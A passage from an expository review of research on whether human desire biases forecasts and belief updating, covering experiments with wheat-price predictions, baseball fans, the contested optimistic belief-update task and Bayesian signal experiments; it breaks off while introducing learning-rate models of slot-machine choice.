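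Paying more for accuracy didn't reduce the bias. The gap was £298 when the maximum bonus was £1, £569 when it was £2 and £645 when it was £5. The increase could easily be chance, but the results are evidence against the theory of "optimal expectations", which Brunnermeier and Parker proposed in 2005. In this theory, people in effect choose how optimistic to be, weighing the pleasure of looking forward to a good outcome against what they lose by being wrong. Mayraz calculated that, if the theory were right, doubling the bonus would halve the bias and a bonus five times as large would cut it to a fifth. His results across the three bonus levels differed significantly from this pattern (p = .014).

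The gap was larger for more uncertain charts, at £635 for the six on which students felt least confident and £269 for the other six. Perhaps students thought that nobody could predict the prices and entered the number they liked, much as people guess a card from an evenly split deck. Mayraz checked this by comparing students, and found a gap of £628 in the more confident half and £276 in the less confident half. Students who thought that financial prices could be predicted were also more biased than those who did not. Neither difference was significant at the usual 5% level, but both were in the opposite direction to what arbitrary guessing would produce.

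In *Why so confident*, Windschitl, Scherer and colleagues (2013) let people choose additional information to read about uncertain outcomes, and used money to make a randomly selected outcome desirable or undesirable. People chose less information supporting an outcome when it was undesirable, and their choices were linked to how likely they later judged the outcome to be. Because the researchers assigned the desire at random, it must have caused the difference in what people chose to read. They did not assign the reading itself, so the link between reading and judgement is weaker evidence of causation. This kind of selection could help explain how a fan, over many years, comes to know mostly facts that favour his team, even if his preference has no direct effect on how he judges any single fact.

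### Making the forecast agree with the wish

Wanting a team to win while expecting it to lose is uncomfortable. According to the cognitive-consistency account of the bias, people may reduce this discomfort by making their preference and forecast agree. That doesn't by itself explain why the forecast should change instead of the preference. Russo and Corbin (2016), in *Not by desire alone*, argue that the forecast is easier to change because it depends on changeable details such as the opponent and today's pitcher, whereas a fan's attachment to a team is usually old and firm.

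Russo and Corbin tested this with 708 baseball fans, each of whom judged eight games, including one involving their favourite team. For each game, the fans saw the teams' records, the starting pitchers and the venue. Some fans first said which team they wanted to win and how much they cared, then which team they thought would win and how confident they were. Others answered in the reverse order. Russo and Corbin then subtracted the average forecast of four statistical models from each fan's estimate of the preferred team's chances.

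Under ordinary conditions, fans rated their favourite's chances 15 points higher than the models did. The answer scale may have inflated this figure, because fans had to pick a winner and then give a confidence between 50% and 100%. A fan who picked his team but gave it a 45% chance could not report that number. The comparison with the models can also mislead. In one game, Yankees fans overestimated their team's chances by 24 points on average, while the few Rangers fans underestimated theirs by 8. Relative to the researchers' estimate of a neutral person's answer, however, both groups favoured their own team by similar amounts.

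Halfway through the games, Russo and Corbin tried to strengthen some fans' desire for consistency by giving them three minutes to explain why most people today reject the prejudices of a century ago, even though people have basically not changed. The other fans answered an easier version without the apparent contradiction. Everyone then read an article on the evolution of the horse. This delay was meant to leave the desire for consistency unsatisfied in the fans who had struggled with the puzzle.

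After the harder puzzle, fans who stated their preference first showed a bias of 18.6 points, slightly more than the usual 15. Those who made their forecast first showed a bias of 6.2 points. Russo and Corbin attribute the smaller bias to these fans making their forecasts consistent with the facts they had just read, before they were asked about their preference. Without the harder puzzle, the order of the questions did not affect the bias.

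The drop to 6.2 points is a problem for the single-state view. Among fans who forecast first, those who had done the harder puzzle rated how much they cared about the result at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 84.9 for those who had not, a difference well within chance. Their bias was less than half as large, although they wanted their teams to win about as much. If wanting a win were the same state as expecting one, a change in expectation should have come with a change in desire. The evidence is thin, though, because only 78 fans both forecast first and judged their favourite's game after the harder puzzle.

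### Preparing for the outcome

Forecasts matter mainly because people act on them. In *Behaving Optimistically*, Stuart, Windschitl and colleagues (2015) manipulated which outcome people wanted from an uncertain event they couldn't control, then measured how they prepared for it. The first of the five studies used hypothetical events, the second and third used a computer activity that recorded behaviour on every trial, and the last two used the ending of a videotaped basketball game.

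People tended to behave as if the outcome they wanted was more likely, rather than preparing for the worst, as they might have done to brace themselves or avoid tempting fate. So desire affects how people act as well as what they tell an experimenter.

It is harder to tell whether desire changes behaviour by changing belief. A farmer who hopes for rain may leave his irrigation pump in the shed because he has come to think rain is likely. Or he may think the chance is 50% and dislike spending the afternoon preparing for a drought. In the second case his desire affects his action directly, as desires do on the two-state view. On the single-state view, a raised prediction of rain would produce the same behaviour, so leaving the pump in the shed doesn't by itself favour either view.

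### Does a stronger desire produce a larger bias?

If the single-state view is right, the more a person wants an outcome, the more likely they must think it is, given the same evidence. Some of the fan data fit this. Each week, Massey and colleagues asked half the fans in their study how badly they wanted their favourite team to win its next game. With the usual controls, fans were about 5 percentage points more likely to pick the team when this rating was one standard deviation higher. The comparison includes changes from week to week, so a fan's lifelong history with a team can't easily explain the result. But the fans gave the ratings after making their predictions, and predicting a win may have made them want it more.

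Russo and Corbin also found that fans who cared more were more biased. Under ordinary conditions, fans who rated the result 20 points more important on the 100-point scale overestimated their team's chances by about 5 points more. The correlation was only 0.21, so how much fans cared accounted for about 4% of the variation in bias.

These fans chose their own teams and how devoted to be, so the more devoted ones may also have had more one-sided information. A better test would randomly vary how much people gain from the outcome. Raising a bonus for accuracy doesn't do this, because it makes mistakes more costly without making anyone want a high price more. Mayraz ran two sessions in which the wheat price affected students' earnings only half as much as usual. The gap between Farmers and Bakers was £260 in those sessions and £495 in the others, close to what a bias proportional to the stakes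 would produce. But only 24 students in the analysis had the lower stakes, and the standard error of their £260 gap was £289. The data can't rule out that halving the stakes made no difference, or that it removed the bias altogether.

Comparing experiments gives no sign that much stronger desires produce much larger biases. Football fans presumably care much more about their team than anyone cares about winning a dollar, but their bias was no larger. Fans picked their favourite team about 19 percentage points more often than other teams. In the card experiment by Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, the prospect of winning a dollar also raised predictions of a card by 19 points, from 50% to 69%. When the odds were even, the dollar had the larger effect, 30 points against about 20 for the favourite team. The comparison is only rough, because fans know something about football and nobody knows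 which card comes next.

The evidence therefore suggests that the bias grows somewhat with desire, but it doesn't establish the steady rise that the single-state view requires. A modest rise would also be consistent with desire and prediction being separate states, because someone who cares more has more reason to look for encouraging facts and to give them weight.

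## Revising one's own risk after seeing the statistics

The football fans in Massey and colleagues' study were as biased after four months of results as after four weeks. A bias could survive that much evidence if people give good news more weight than bad, which is called asymmetric updating. The best-known evidence for asymmetric updating comes from a task in which people estimate their own risk of various misfortunes, see how often these happen to others, and estimate again. Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about whether the task reveals a bias.

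### The belief-update task

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, gave the task to 19 people aged 19 to 27 in a brain scanner. On each trial, a screen showed one of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease, and the participant spent four seconds imagining it happening to them. They had up to six seconds to estimate the chance that it would happen. The screen then showed the event's base rate among people living in similar circumstances. After 40 events, participants went through the same 40 again and gave new estimates. They then repeated the procedure with the other 40.

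Suppose someone estimates their risk of cancer at 40% and then learns that the base rate is 30%. This is good news, and in the researchers' illustration the person lowers their estimate to 31%. For someone who starts at 10%, the same base rate is bad news, and in the illustration that person raises their estimate only to 14%.

Of the 19 participants, 15 changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news. Sharot and colleagues also measured how much revisions grew with the size of the error. For every extra 10 points of error, revisions were about 7 points larger after good news but only about 3 points larger after bad news. The relationship was stronger after good news in all 19 participants.

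The researchers checked several simpler explanations. Participants remembered good and bad statistics equally well. The asymmetry remained after controlling for how unpleasant, familiar and emotionally arousing participants found the events. In half the scanning runs, participants estimated the chance that the event would *not* happen, so a tendency to treat high numbers differently from low ones can't explain the result. All the base rates were between 10% and 70% on a scale from 3% to 77%, which left equal room for guesses that were too high and too low.

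The scans measured blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. When the news was good, activity in parts of the left and middle frontal cortex and in the cerebellum rose with the size of the error. Activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus, part of the frontal lobe, fell as the error grew when the news was bad. This second relationship was weaker in the 11 people who scored above the group's average on an optimism questionnaire than in the other eight. It was also weaker in people with a larger asymmetry in their estimates, although that correlation only just reached significance. Sharot and colleagues concluded that optimistic people's brains register unwelcome errors less fully. However, comparisons among only 19 people may not replicate, and a scan can't show that desire caused the difference.

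The task tests the effect of desire less directly than the card and wheat-price experiments do. Nobody assigned the desires at random, since everyone wants to avoid cancer, and people can influence many of these events. Someone who learns that burglary is more common than they thought may decide to buy a better lock, and then has a good reason to raise their estimate of their own risk only a little. Learning that burglary is less common than they thought gives them no such reason to limit how far they lower it.

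### How an unbiased person can look optimistic

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argue that the asymmetry is a statistical artefact. Much the same group had already questioned the evidence three years earlier, in *Autism, optimism and positive events* (Harris, Shah and colleagues, 2013). The problem is that participants estimate their own risk but receive a statistic about other people. A non-smoker should put their risk of lung cancer below the average both before and after learning it. To detect a bias, researchers need to know how far the estimate should have moved.

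Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be worked out in odds. Suppose two people each have reason to rate their own odds of some illness at 0.375 times the average person's. Anna thinks the base rate is 40%, or odds of 0.667 (0.4 divided by 0.6), so her own odds are 0.25, a 20% chance. Ben thinks the base rate is 20%, or odds of 0.25, so his own odds are 0.094, an 8.6% chance.

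Both now learn that the base rate is 30%, or odds of 0.429. Multiplying those odds by 0.375 gives each of them odds of 0.161, or a 13.8% chance. Anna's estimate has fallen by 6.2 percentage points after good news, and Ben's has risen by 5.3 after bad news. The good news had the larger effect even though both had been wrong about the base rate by 10 points and both reasoned correctly.

The direction of the difference depends on how people compare themselves with the average:

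| Own odds relative to the average person's | Thought the base rate was 40%, learns 30% | Thought the base rate was 20%, learns 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 times | 20.0% to 13.8% (down 6.2) | 8.6% to 13.8% (up 5.3) |
| The same | 40.0% to 30.0% (down 10.0) | 20.0% to 30.0% (up 10.0) |
| 2.67 times | 64.0% to 53.3% (down 10.7) | 40.0% to 53.3% (up 13.3) |

People who think they are safer than average look optimistic, and people who think they are in more danger look pessimistic. This happens because equal changes in the base rate don't produce equal changes in a person's own risk. For someone with below-average risk, a rise in the base rate from 30% to 40% raises their own risk more than a rise from 20% to 30%.

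Sharot's scoring rule can also misclassify good news as bad, because it compares the statistic with the participant's estimate of their *own* risk. Anna had put her own risk at 20% and the average at 40%. A base rate of 30% was therefore good news for her, but the rule would count it as bad.

Shah and colleagues supported the argument with simulations and five experiments, in which they compared people's revisions with the Bayesian standard. They found no evidence of optimistic updating. Some of the experiments included pleasant events as well as misfortunes, which helps distinguish the artefact from a real bias. If Anna and Ben were estimating their chances of a windfall, with the same numbers, Anna's larger revision would follow bad news and the pair would look pessimistic. People with a real optimistic bias would still respond more to good news. Shah and colleagues found more updating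 after good news for misfortunes and after bad news for pleasant events, the pattern the artefact would produce. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* called this pattern a crucial prediction of their argument, and added that if they are right, the brain scans from such studies are uninterpretable too.

A related artefact affects older research that asked people to compare their risk with the average person's. As *Unrealistic comparative optimism* explains, Harris and Hahn had shown that rare events can make a group of rational people seem optimistic. If a disease strikes one person in twenty and everyone knows who will get it, nineteen out of twenty people will correctly say that their risk is below average. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* also reports new studies, four of which found no sign of optimism.

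Shah and colleagues wrote that no robust test of optimistic updating existed and that every technique they had used had important weaknesses. Their five experiments therefore give reason to doubt the bias but can't show that it doesn't exist.

### Garrett and Sharot's three tests

*Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) replied to the objections about misclassified news, the Bayesian standard and pleasant events. On misclassification, it cited two earlier studies in which participants estimated the base rate as well as their own risk. The asymmetry remained when the news was sorted by whether the statistic was better or worse than the participant's estimate of the base rate. One of these studies, *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014), also examined how people revised their estimates of the risk to the population.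 Those revisions were asymmetric too, but people's prior beliefs could account for the pattern, whereas the asymmetry about their own risk was robust.

Garrett and Sharot then calculated how far each estimate by that study's 32 participants should have moved under Bayes' rule. The participants departed further from this benchmark after bad news than after good news.

Garrett and Sharot also objected to one of Shah's simulations, in which 52 imaginary people all learned that a base rate was 30%. The artefact favours optimism only if people rate their own odds below the average person's. On average, the imaginary people rated their own odds at 0.70 times the average person's, while the real participants rated theirs at 1.12 times, which was not significantly different from 1. But an average of ratios can mislead, which weakens this objection. Someone who rates their odds of a burglary at half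 the average and their odds of a broken leg at double has an average ratio of 1.25, although halving and doubling cancel out. Garrett and Sharot acknowledge that their participants rated their own risks lower than other people's on average, even with a mean ratio above 1. The comparison with the Bayesian benchmark is better evidence because it uses a separate expected revision for each event.

Garrett and Sharot's criticism of the experiments with pleasant events is more convincing. Some of these events, such as receiving a present, were almost certain to happen in a lifetime, so people had little room to raise their estimates. Garrett and Sharot also say that Shah and colleagues made up the statistics for these events. Above all, most of the base rates were low. If the true figure is 20%, a guess can be up to 80 points too high but only 20 points too low. When people guess at random and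 then move halfway to the truth, those who guessed too high lower their estimates by 20 points on average, while those who guessed too low raise theirs by only 5. The larger change therefore follows good news when the event is a misfortune and bad news when it is pleasant.

Garrett and Sharot simulated a thousand experiments with unbiased participants, using the base rates from two of Shah's experiments. Every simulation produced an optimistic pattern for misfortunes and a pessimistic one for pleasant events. This greatly weakens Shah's result for pleasant events, although Shah and colleagues reported that the result held in two of the experiments when they controlled for the size of people's errors. The simulations also support Shah's more general point that unbiased people can look optimistic in this task.

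For a fairer test, Garrett and Sharot asked 227 people which everyday events had happened to them in the past month, and used the answers as base rates. They chose 54 pleasant and unpleasant events so that the base rates for each kind centred on 50%. Another 142 people then estimated their chances of experiencing each event in the next month, saw the base rate and estimated again. For unpleasant events, they changed their estimates by an average of 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad. For pleasant events, the averages were 8.7 and 7.8. Both differences were significant after controlling for the size of the errors and memory for the statistics.

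Spreading the base rates evenly deals with the problem of unequal room on the scale. But the participants didn't estimate the base rates, so Garrett and Sharot classified the news by comparing each statistic with the person's estimate of their own risk, and couldn't calculate a Bayesian benchmark. The objection illustrated by Anna and Ben therefore still applies. Garrett and Sharot also excluded 56 of the 200 recruits because their questionnaire scores suggested possible depression, so the results may apply only to people in fairly good spirits.

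### A benchmark that points the other way

Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, did collect estimates of the base rate. For each of 80 misfortunes, their 27 participants estimated the base rate and then their own risk, saw what they took to be the real base rate, and estimated their own risk again. Their earlier answers stayed on the screen, so they didn't have to remember them.

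Kuzmanovic and Rigoux altered the base rates without telling the participants. Whether an event was good or bad news for a given participant was random, so differences between events should not affect the comparison between good and bad news. The changes also kept participants' errors about the base rate nearly equal, at 13.5 points for good news and 13.9 for bad.

| | After good news | After bad news |
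|---|---|---|
| Revision that Bayes' rule required | 11.0 points | 12.0 points |
| Revision that participants made | 7.5 points | 6.5 points |
| Share of the required revision | 68% | 54% |

Participants revised their estimates too little after both good and bad news, but especially after bad news. Unbiased reasoners with the same starting estimates would have revised slightly more after bad news than after good news, so the artefact can't explain this asymmetry and, if anything, made the bias look smaller than it was.

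Kuzmanovic and Rigoux also fitted several mathematical models to the revisions. A Bayesian model that allowed different responses to good and bad news did better than one that treated them alike. A simpler model did better still. It treated each revision as proportional to the participant's error about the base rate, after reducing that error for people who thought themselves very different from the average. In this model, participants corrected 81% of the adjusted error after good news and 69% after bad news.

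This is the best evidence for a real asymmetry, although the raw difference was only 1.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.0). Altering the base rates may also have made bad news less believable. The stated risk of a misfortune averaged 59% in the bad news and 34% in the good news, and people might reasonably doubt that most people will suffer a particular misfortune, whatever they hope. None of the participants distrusted the statistics in general, but 60% said that some had seemed odd. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux argue that random assignment should balance out such effects, but it balances only the events. High figures could still be less plausible than low ones, and the researchers didn't ask how much participants trusted each number.

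*A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* made another comparison with Bayes' rule and also found that people generally revise their beliefs too little. But more of its participants were pessimistic than optimistic, and a sizeable fraction revised their estimates more or less rationally. So even if Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's result is sound, the bias may not be universal, and an average can hide people with the opposite bias.

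### Events that nobody hopes for or fears

If the task itself produces the asymmetry, it should appear even when people don't care about the outcome. Burton, Harris, Shah and Hahn tested this in *Optimism where there is none* (2022), using life events that participants rated as neither good nor bad. In four online experiments, three with 100 people each and one with 200, they reported that people changed their estimates more after learning they had overestimated the likelihood of a neutral event than after learning they had underestimated it, a pattern that would have looked like optimism if the event had been a misfortune.

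Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, reanalysed the data and rejected the conclusion. The main analysis by Burton's group allowed people to differ in how much they revised their estimates overall, but not in how strongly the direction of the news affected them. Ignoring such differences makes chance results look significant too often. Burton's group had explained that the fuller model failed to converge, which means that the software couldn't find a stable solution. Garrett and Sharot replied that this doesn't make the simpler model valid, and turned to four other analyses that Burton's group had placed in a supplement. They give these p-values:

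| Analysis | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 | All 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian revision minus actual revision | .049 | .044 | .013 | .22 | .001 |
| Actual revision divided by Bayesian revision | .001 | .784 | .449 | .93 | .06 |
| Learning rate | .001 | .704 | .324 | .94 | .06 |
| Slope of revision against error | .001 | .662 | .540 | .28 | .07 |

Garrett and Sharot go too far in claiming that the data "clearly" fail to support Burton's conclusion. They stress that three of the four analyses found no significant effect in the combined data, but those three p-values are only just above the usual cutoff of .05, which is a poor basis for saying that there was no asymmetry.

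Burton's group combined only the first three experiments. Garrett and Sharot, who disagree with Burton's group, say the analysis code reserved rows for all 500 participants. They infer that the group first included the fourth experiment and later removed it. The fourth experiment used only 20 of the 51 events in the others, which might have been a reason to leave it out, but Garrett and Sharot say the group gave no reason.

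They also found problems in the design. The base rates averaged about 30% on a scale from 0 to 100, so estimates again had more room to fall than to rise. Each person rated only about seven events in each direction as neutral, which made the results noisy.

In their own experiment, Garrett and Sharot tested 100 people online with 39 events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. They returned to the original scale from 3% to 77% and to base rates between 10% and 70%. Participants each rated about 19 events as neutral, and for these their revisions were about the same size in both directions (p = .74). The slopes didn't differ significantly either. The result held when they used Burton's simpler model and when they excluded events that might have been misclassified. The excluded events made up a quarter of the neutral trials, so misclassification isn't always rare.

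Three other analyses did find an asymmetry. Garrett and Sharot describe two of them as showing the opposite of Burton's effect and one as agreeing with it. But by their own definitions, both Bayesian measures show the same asymmetry. People fell 8 points short of the Bayesian revision when they should have lowered an estimate, and 4 points short when they should have raised one. This is the reverse of the pattern Kuzmanovic and Rigoux found for misfortunes, so it can't explain their result. But it shows that comparing people with a Bayesian benchmark can reveal an asymmetry even when nobody cares about the outcome. Garrett and Sharot didn't preregister the study, meaning they didn't publicly commit to an analysis beforehand.

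The new experiment suggests that the original scale doesn't by itself make people revise downwards more than upwards. It is a weaker test of Shah's argument about odds. The artefact Shah describes arises when people think an event is less likely to happen to them than to others, which they often think about misfortunes but have no obvious reason to think about buying detergent. If they put their own odds of buying it close to the average, unbiased reasoning produces no asymmetry, so the detergent question can't reveal the artefact even if it distorts the results for cancer and robbery.

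### Changes with mood and circumstances

If an asymmetry exists, it seems to vary with people's state of mind. In *Losing the rose tinted glasses* (2014), Garrett, Sharot and colleagues gave the task to healthy people and patients with clinical depression, and found that the patients updated without the bias. Drugs may affect it too. In *Toward a Neurobiology of Unrealistic Optimism* (2012), Shah discusses an experiment in which L-DOPA, a drug that increases dopamine, reduced updating after bad news.

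In *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, Iraj Khalid and colleagues (2024) compared 58 people who did the task outside the pandemic with 65 who did it during the pandemic. The first group updated their estimates more after good news than after bad news, but this bias faded in the second group. The second group responded less to good news, had more confidence in the base rates and revised their estimates more in line with Bayes' rule.

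The researchers couldn't assign people to live through a pandemic, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, people presumably wanted to avoid illness and robbery at least as much during the pandemic as outside it. If the asymmetry can fade while the desire remains, it must depend on something besides the strength of that desire. One candidate is the greater confidence in base rates, which a proponent of active inference would describe as giving the statistics more precision.

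### Why a real asymmetry would not make belief and desire the same

Shah and colleagues showed that larger average revisions after good news than after bad news are not enough to demonstrate optimism, because researchers also need to know what participants thought the base rate was, how they compared themselves with the average, and how much room the scale left them to revise. Their opponents have shown that some asymmetry remains in several samples after correcting for one or more of these problems. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's study corrects for the most and found a small bias in 27 people. A small bias in how people learn about their own risks therefore seems more likely than not. Its cause is less certain, since doubts about high figures and plans to take precautions could also make people respond less to bad news.

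Even if desire is the cause, the estimates don't look like desires. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's participants initially put their own risk of these misfortunes at about 40% on average. If wanting to avoid a car theft meant confidently predicting that none will happen, their estimates should have been much lower. After bad news, they raised their estimates by more than half as much as Bayes' rule required. But someone who raises their estimated risk of cancer from 10% to 14% doesn't start to want cancer, or mind it any less.

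A defender of the single-state view could say that the desire to avoid cancer is an optimistic prior, which evidence can only partly overcome. A fixed prior of this kind could produce some asymmetry without any bias in learning. If it always cut a person's odds to 0.375 times the average, for example, the person would act exactly like Anna and Ben and respond slightly more to good news. But the Bayesian benchmark already accounts for this, because it starts from the person's own estimate, however optimistic. A fixed prior therefore can't explain why Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's participants made larger revisions after good news when the benchmark called for larger ones after bad news.

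To explain this, the defender would have to add that people give welcome news more precision than unwelcome news. But a statistic of 30% is welcome to someone who fears an event and unwelcome to someone who hopes for it, even if both had expected 40%. Something in each person has to register whether they fear the event or hope for it, and the probability they give it doesn't contain that information. On the two-state view, the desire registers this and affects how much the belief changes.

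A later brain-imaging study by Kuzmanovic, Rigoux and Tittgemeyer (2018) fits this description. According to *Pandora's box*, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in valuing rewards, reflected whether an update was favourable. This region also influenced activity in the neighbouring dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, and the strength of that influence predicted how biased each person was. The researchers inferred the influence by comparing statistical models of the scans, without altering activity in either region, so the study is only suggestive evidence that value and belief are separate in the brain.

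## Learning from good and bad signals about oneself, money and past choices

The dispute over life events persists partly because nobody knows exactly how far an unbiased person's estimate should move. Economists have avoided this problem by telling participants how reliable their evidence is. A participant states the probability of an event, receives a signal that is right a known share of the time, and states the probability again. Bayes' rule then gives one correct answer on every trial. Participants earn more, on average, by answering truthfully.

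### Working out the correct answer

Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance that she scored in the top half on a test. She then receives a message saying that she did, and she knows such messages are correct two times in three. Imagine 300 students in her position, 150 in each half. The message "top half" will go to 100 students in the top half and 50 in the bottom half. Of the 150 students who receive it, 100 are in the top half, so her estimate should rise from 50% to 67%.

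A signal that is right two times in three doubles the odds of whatever it indicates, so the student's odds of being in the top half rise from even to 2 to 1. A second "top half" signal would raise them to 4 to 1, or 80%, while a "bottom half" signal would return them to even, or 50%. Good and bad signals cancel out, so anyone who receives equal numbers of each should end with the odds they started with.

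To measure departures from this rule, economists estimate how much weight people give to each kind of signal:

log odds after the signal = δ × log odds before it + β × log of the signal's strength

The strength is the number by which the signal should multiply the odds, here 2 for "top half" and ½ for "bottom half". An unbiased reasoner has δ = 1 and β = 1. If β is 0.5, the student gives the signal half the weight she should on this scale, and her estimate rises only to 59%. Asymmetric updating means β is larger for good news than for bad.

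Participants also need a reason to report what they really think. In one method, the student can win $3 either by being in the top half or through a lottery, and she names the lottery chance that would make the two options equally good to her. A computer then draws a lottery at random. If its chance of winning is higher than the number she named, she plays the lottery. Otherwise, she wins if she is in the top half. Suppose she believes she has a 60% chance of being in the top half but says 80%. If the computer draws a 70% lottery, she doesn't get to play it and is left with what she believes is a 60% chance. Overstating or understating her belief can only reduce her chance of winning.

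### What students learned about themselves

*The Good News-Bad News Effect* (Eil and Rao, 2011) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which people received information about their intelligence and attractiveness. Their estimates followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news. After bad news, they took little account of how strong the evidence was, revised their estimates much less predictably, and became averse to learning more. In a neutral control task, the direction of the news made no difference. These results suggest that people handle unwelcome news about themselves badly, but not that they always give it less weight.

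In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011) directly estimated how much weight people give to good and bad signals about themselves. At a large private university, 1,058 students took a four-minute intelligence test online and stated the probability that they had scored in the top half. Each student then received four signals, each with a 75% chance of being correct, and gave a new estimate after each one. To explain the 75%, the researchers told students that one of two robots would report on their score. "Wise Bob" always told the truth, "Joke Bob" answered at random, and each was equally likely to report.

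The main analysis left out students who ever moved their estimate in the wrong direction and students who never moved it at all. Among the 656 who remained, the weight was 0.370 on good signals and 0.302 on bad ones, a highly significant difference. A student who starts at 50% should go up to 75% after a good signal and down to 25% after a bad one. With these weights, she goes up to 60% or down to 42%. Her main error is responding too little to both kinds of news, which economists call conservatism. Her responses to good and bad news differ by only about 2 points, while each should have been 25 points.

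Small differences can still add up. By chance, 224 students received two good signals and two bad ones, which should have left their estimates unchanged, but their confidence rose by 4.8 points on average. The asymmetry remained when the researchers included the students they had excluded. It was also about as large among high scorers on the test as among low scorers, so weak reasoning skills probably don't explain it.

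Mobius and colleagues explain both biases with a version of the optimal-expectations theory that did poorly in Mayraz's wheat-price experiment. Giving good news extra weight lets a person enjoy more confidence in her ability, but it makes that confidence swing more from signal to signal, which can lead to worse decisions later. Responding less to all news limits the swings.

If enjoyment of the belief causes the biases, they should shrink when students learn about someone else. A month later, 78 of the students did the task again with signals about a robot's performance instead of their own. The researchers set the robot's starting chance of being a top performer close to the student's own earlier estimate. They then compared the two tasks for students who had seen the same sequence of signals in both:

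| | Weight on good signals | Weight on bad signals |
|---|---|---|
| Own performance, consistent students only | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Robot's performance, consistent students only | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Own performance, all students | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Robot's performance, all students | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The consistent students responded about twice as strongly to news about the robot as to news about themselves, so they were much less conservative when their own ability was not in question. The gap between the good-news and bad-news weights was about 0.10 in both cases. Mobius and colleagues say that asymmetry fell too, because the good-news weight was 29% larger than the bad-news weight for the students themselves and only 15% larger for the robot. With all the students included, the gap was larger for the robot than for themselves, and statistically significant (p = .03). The comparison among consistent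 students also rests on only 160 answers, eight per person, from about 20 people.

The final version of *Managing Self-Confidence*, published in 2022, draws on a series of experiments and again reports that both conservatism and asymmetry were substantially weaker in a control task where self-image was not at stake. The 2011 figures support this for conservatism, but they provide little evidence that the asymmetry depends on self-image.

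### Dice, temperatures and eighty dollars

Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, compared events that students cared about with events they did not. He asked 326 students at New York University about four events. Two were particular dice rolls, each with a chance of about 11%. The third was having estimated the temperature in New York on a random day of the previous year to within five degrees Fahrenheit. The fourth was scoring in the top 15% on a mathematics and English quiz, though about 30% of the students judged an anonymous partner's score instead.

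For each event, students drew a token from a bag to find out whether they stood to win $80 if the event had happened. Half the tokens were marked $80 and half $0. Students then received three signals, each correct two times in three. Coutts explained the signals with a story about three gremlins, two who always told the truth and one who always lied.

If desire biases learning, students should give relatively more weight to signals that an event happened when they want it to have happened. When they had $80 at stake or were judging their own quiz score, they gave a weight of 0.594 to signals that the event had happened and 0.782 to signals that it had not. When they had no stake, the weights were 0.576 and 0.812. Students gave more weight to signals that the event had not happened in both cases, and the size of this asymmetry did not differ significantly between them (p = .55).

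| Event | Weight on signals that it happened | Weight on signals that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Own quiz score | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Partner's quiz score | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Easier dice question | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Harder dice question | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Temperature | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The table shows that a single comparison can mislead. The pessimistic tilt was even larger for the dice, which have nothing to do with anyone's ability, than for people's own quiz performance, and having money on the dice made no significant difference. A researcher who had only the two quiz conditions might conclude that people are pessimistic about themselves and even-handed about others. A single comparison can also mislead about differences between men and women. Mobius and colleagues found that women revised their estimates less than men and thought this might have to do with managing self-confidence, but Coutts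 found the same difference for events with no bearing on self-confidence.

Coutts suggests that the tilt toward bad news arose because people seem to give too little weight to whichever kind of signal they see less often. The events in his experiment were unlikely, so 63% of the signals were negative. In the final round, students who had received one positive signal and two negative ones gave positive signals a weight of 0.31 and negative signals a weight of 0.97. For students with two positive signals and one negative one, the weights were 0.86 and 0.56. Coutts proposed this explanation only after seeing the results, and it can't easily explain the extra weight on good news in the experiment by Mobius and colleagues, where good and bad signals were about equally common.

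Coutts's null result rules out a large effect of desire on learning, but not one as small as the gap of 0.07 that Mobius and colleagues found. In Coutts's study, caring about the event shifted the balance by 0.05 towards good news. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.20 for this shift, which includes 0.07.

An experiment by the economist Kai Barron, which Coutts cites as a complement to his own, involved only money. Participants saw two urns, one with five blue balls and three red, the other with three blue and five red. They knew the chance that each urn was the one in use, then saw five balls drawn from that urn, each put back before the next draw. For some participants, one urn was worth £10 and the other 10p. For the rest, both were worth 10p. A blue ball should raise the probability of the urn with more blue balls from 50% to 62.5%, whether or not that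 urn is the valuable one.

Participants did not give good news more weight than bad, and on average their estimates were close to what Bayes' rule prescribes. Barron also corrected for hedging, which could have hidden an optimistic bias, as in Mayraz's experiment. He measured how much each person shaded their answers when they knew the correct probability, and adjusted their other answers accordingly. People differed a lot in how they revised their estimates, but he found no sizeable group of optimists among them.

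Like news about money, news about ability doesn't reliably produce an asymmetry. This counts against an idea the money experiments might suggest, that people weigh good and bad news unequally only when it touches their self-image. Coutts mentions an experiment by Buser and colleagues that closely resembled the one by Mobius and colleagues and found no asymmetry in its main analysis, and another by Ertac in which people gave more weight to bad news about their performance. Self-image also doesn't easily explain the small asymmetry that Kuzmanovic and Rigoux found with misfortunes, since having a car stolen reflects little on a person's worth.

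### Learning which machine pays

Other evidence for unequal learning comes from experiments in which people repeatedly choose between options, such as two slot machines, and learn from the payoffs which is better. They never state a probability. Garrett and Sharot point out that this trial-and-error learning differs from the life-event task, where people don't learn which actions bring rewards.

In a standard model of this process, a person keeps an estimate of each machine's value and, after each play, moves it part of the way towards what the machine paid. The learning rate is the fraction of that distance the estimate moves. If someone expects a machine to pay out half the time and has a learning rate of 0.2, a win raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.6 and a loss lowers it to 0.4.

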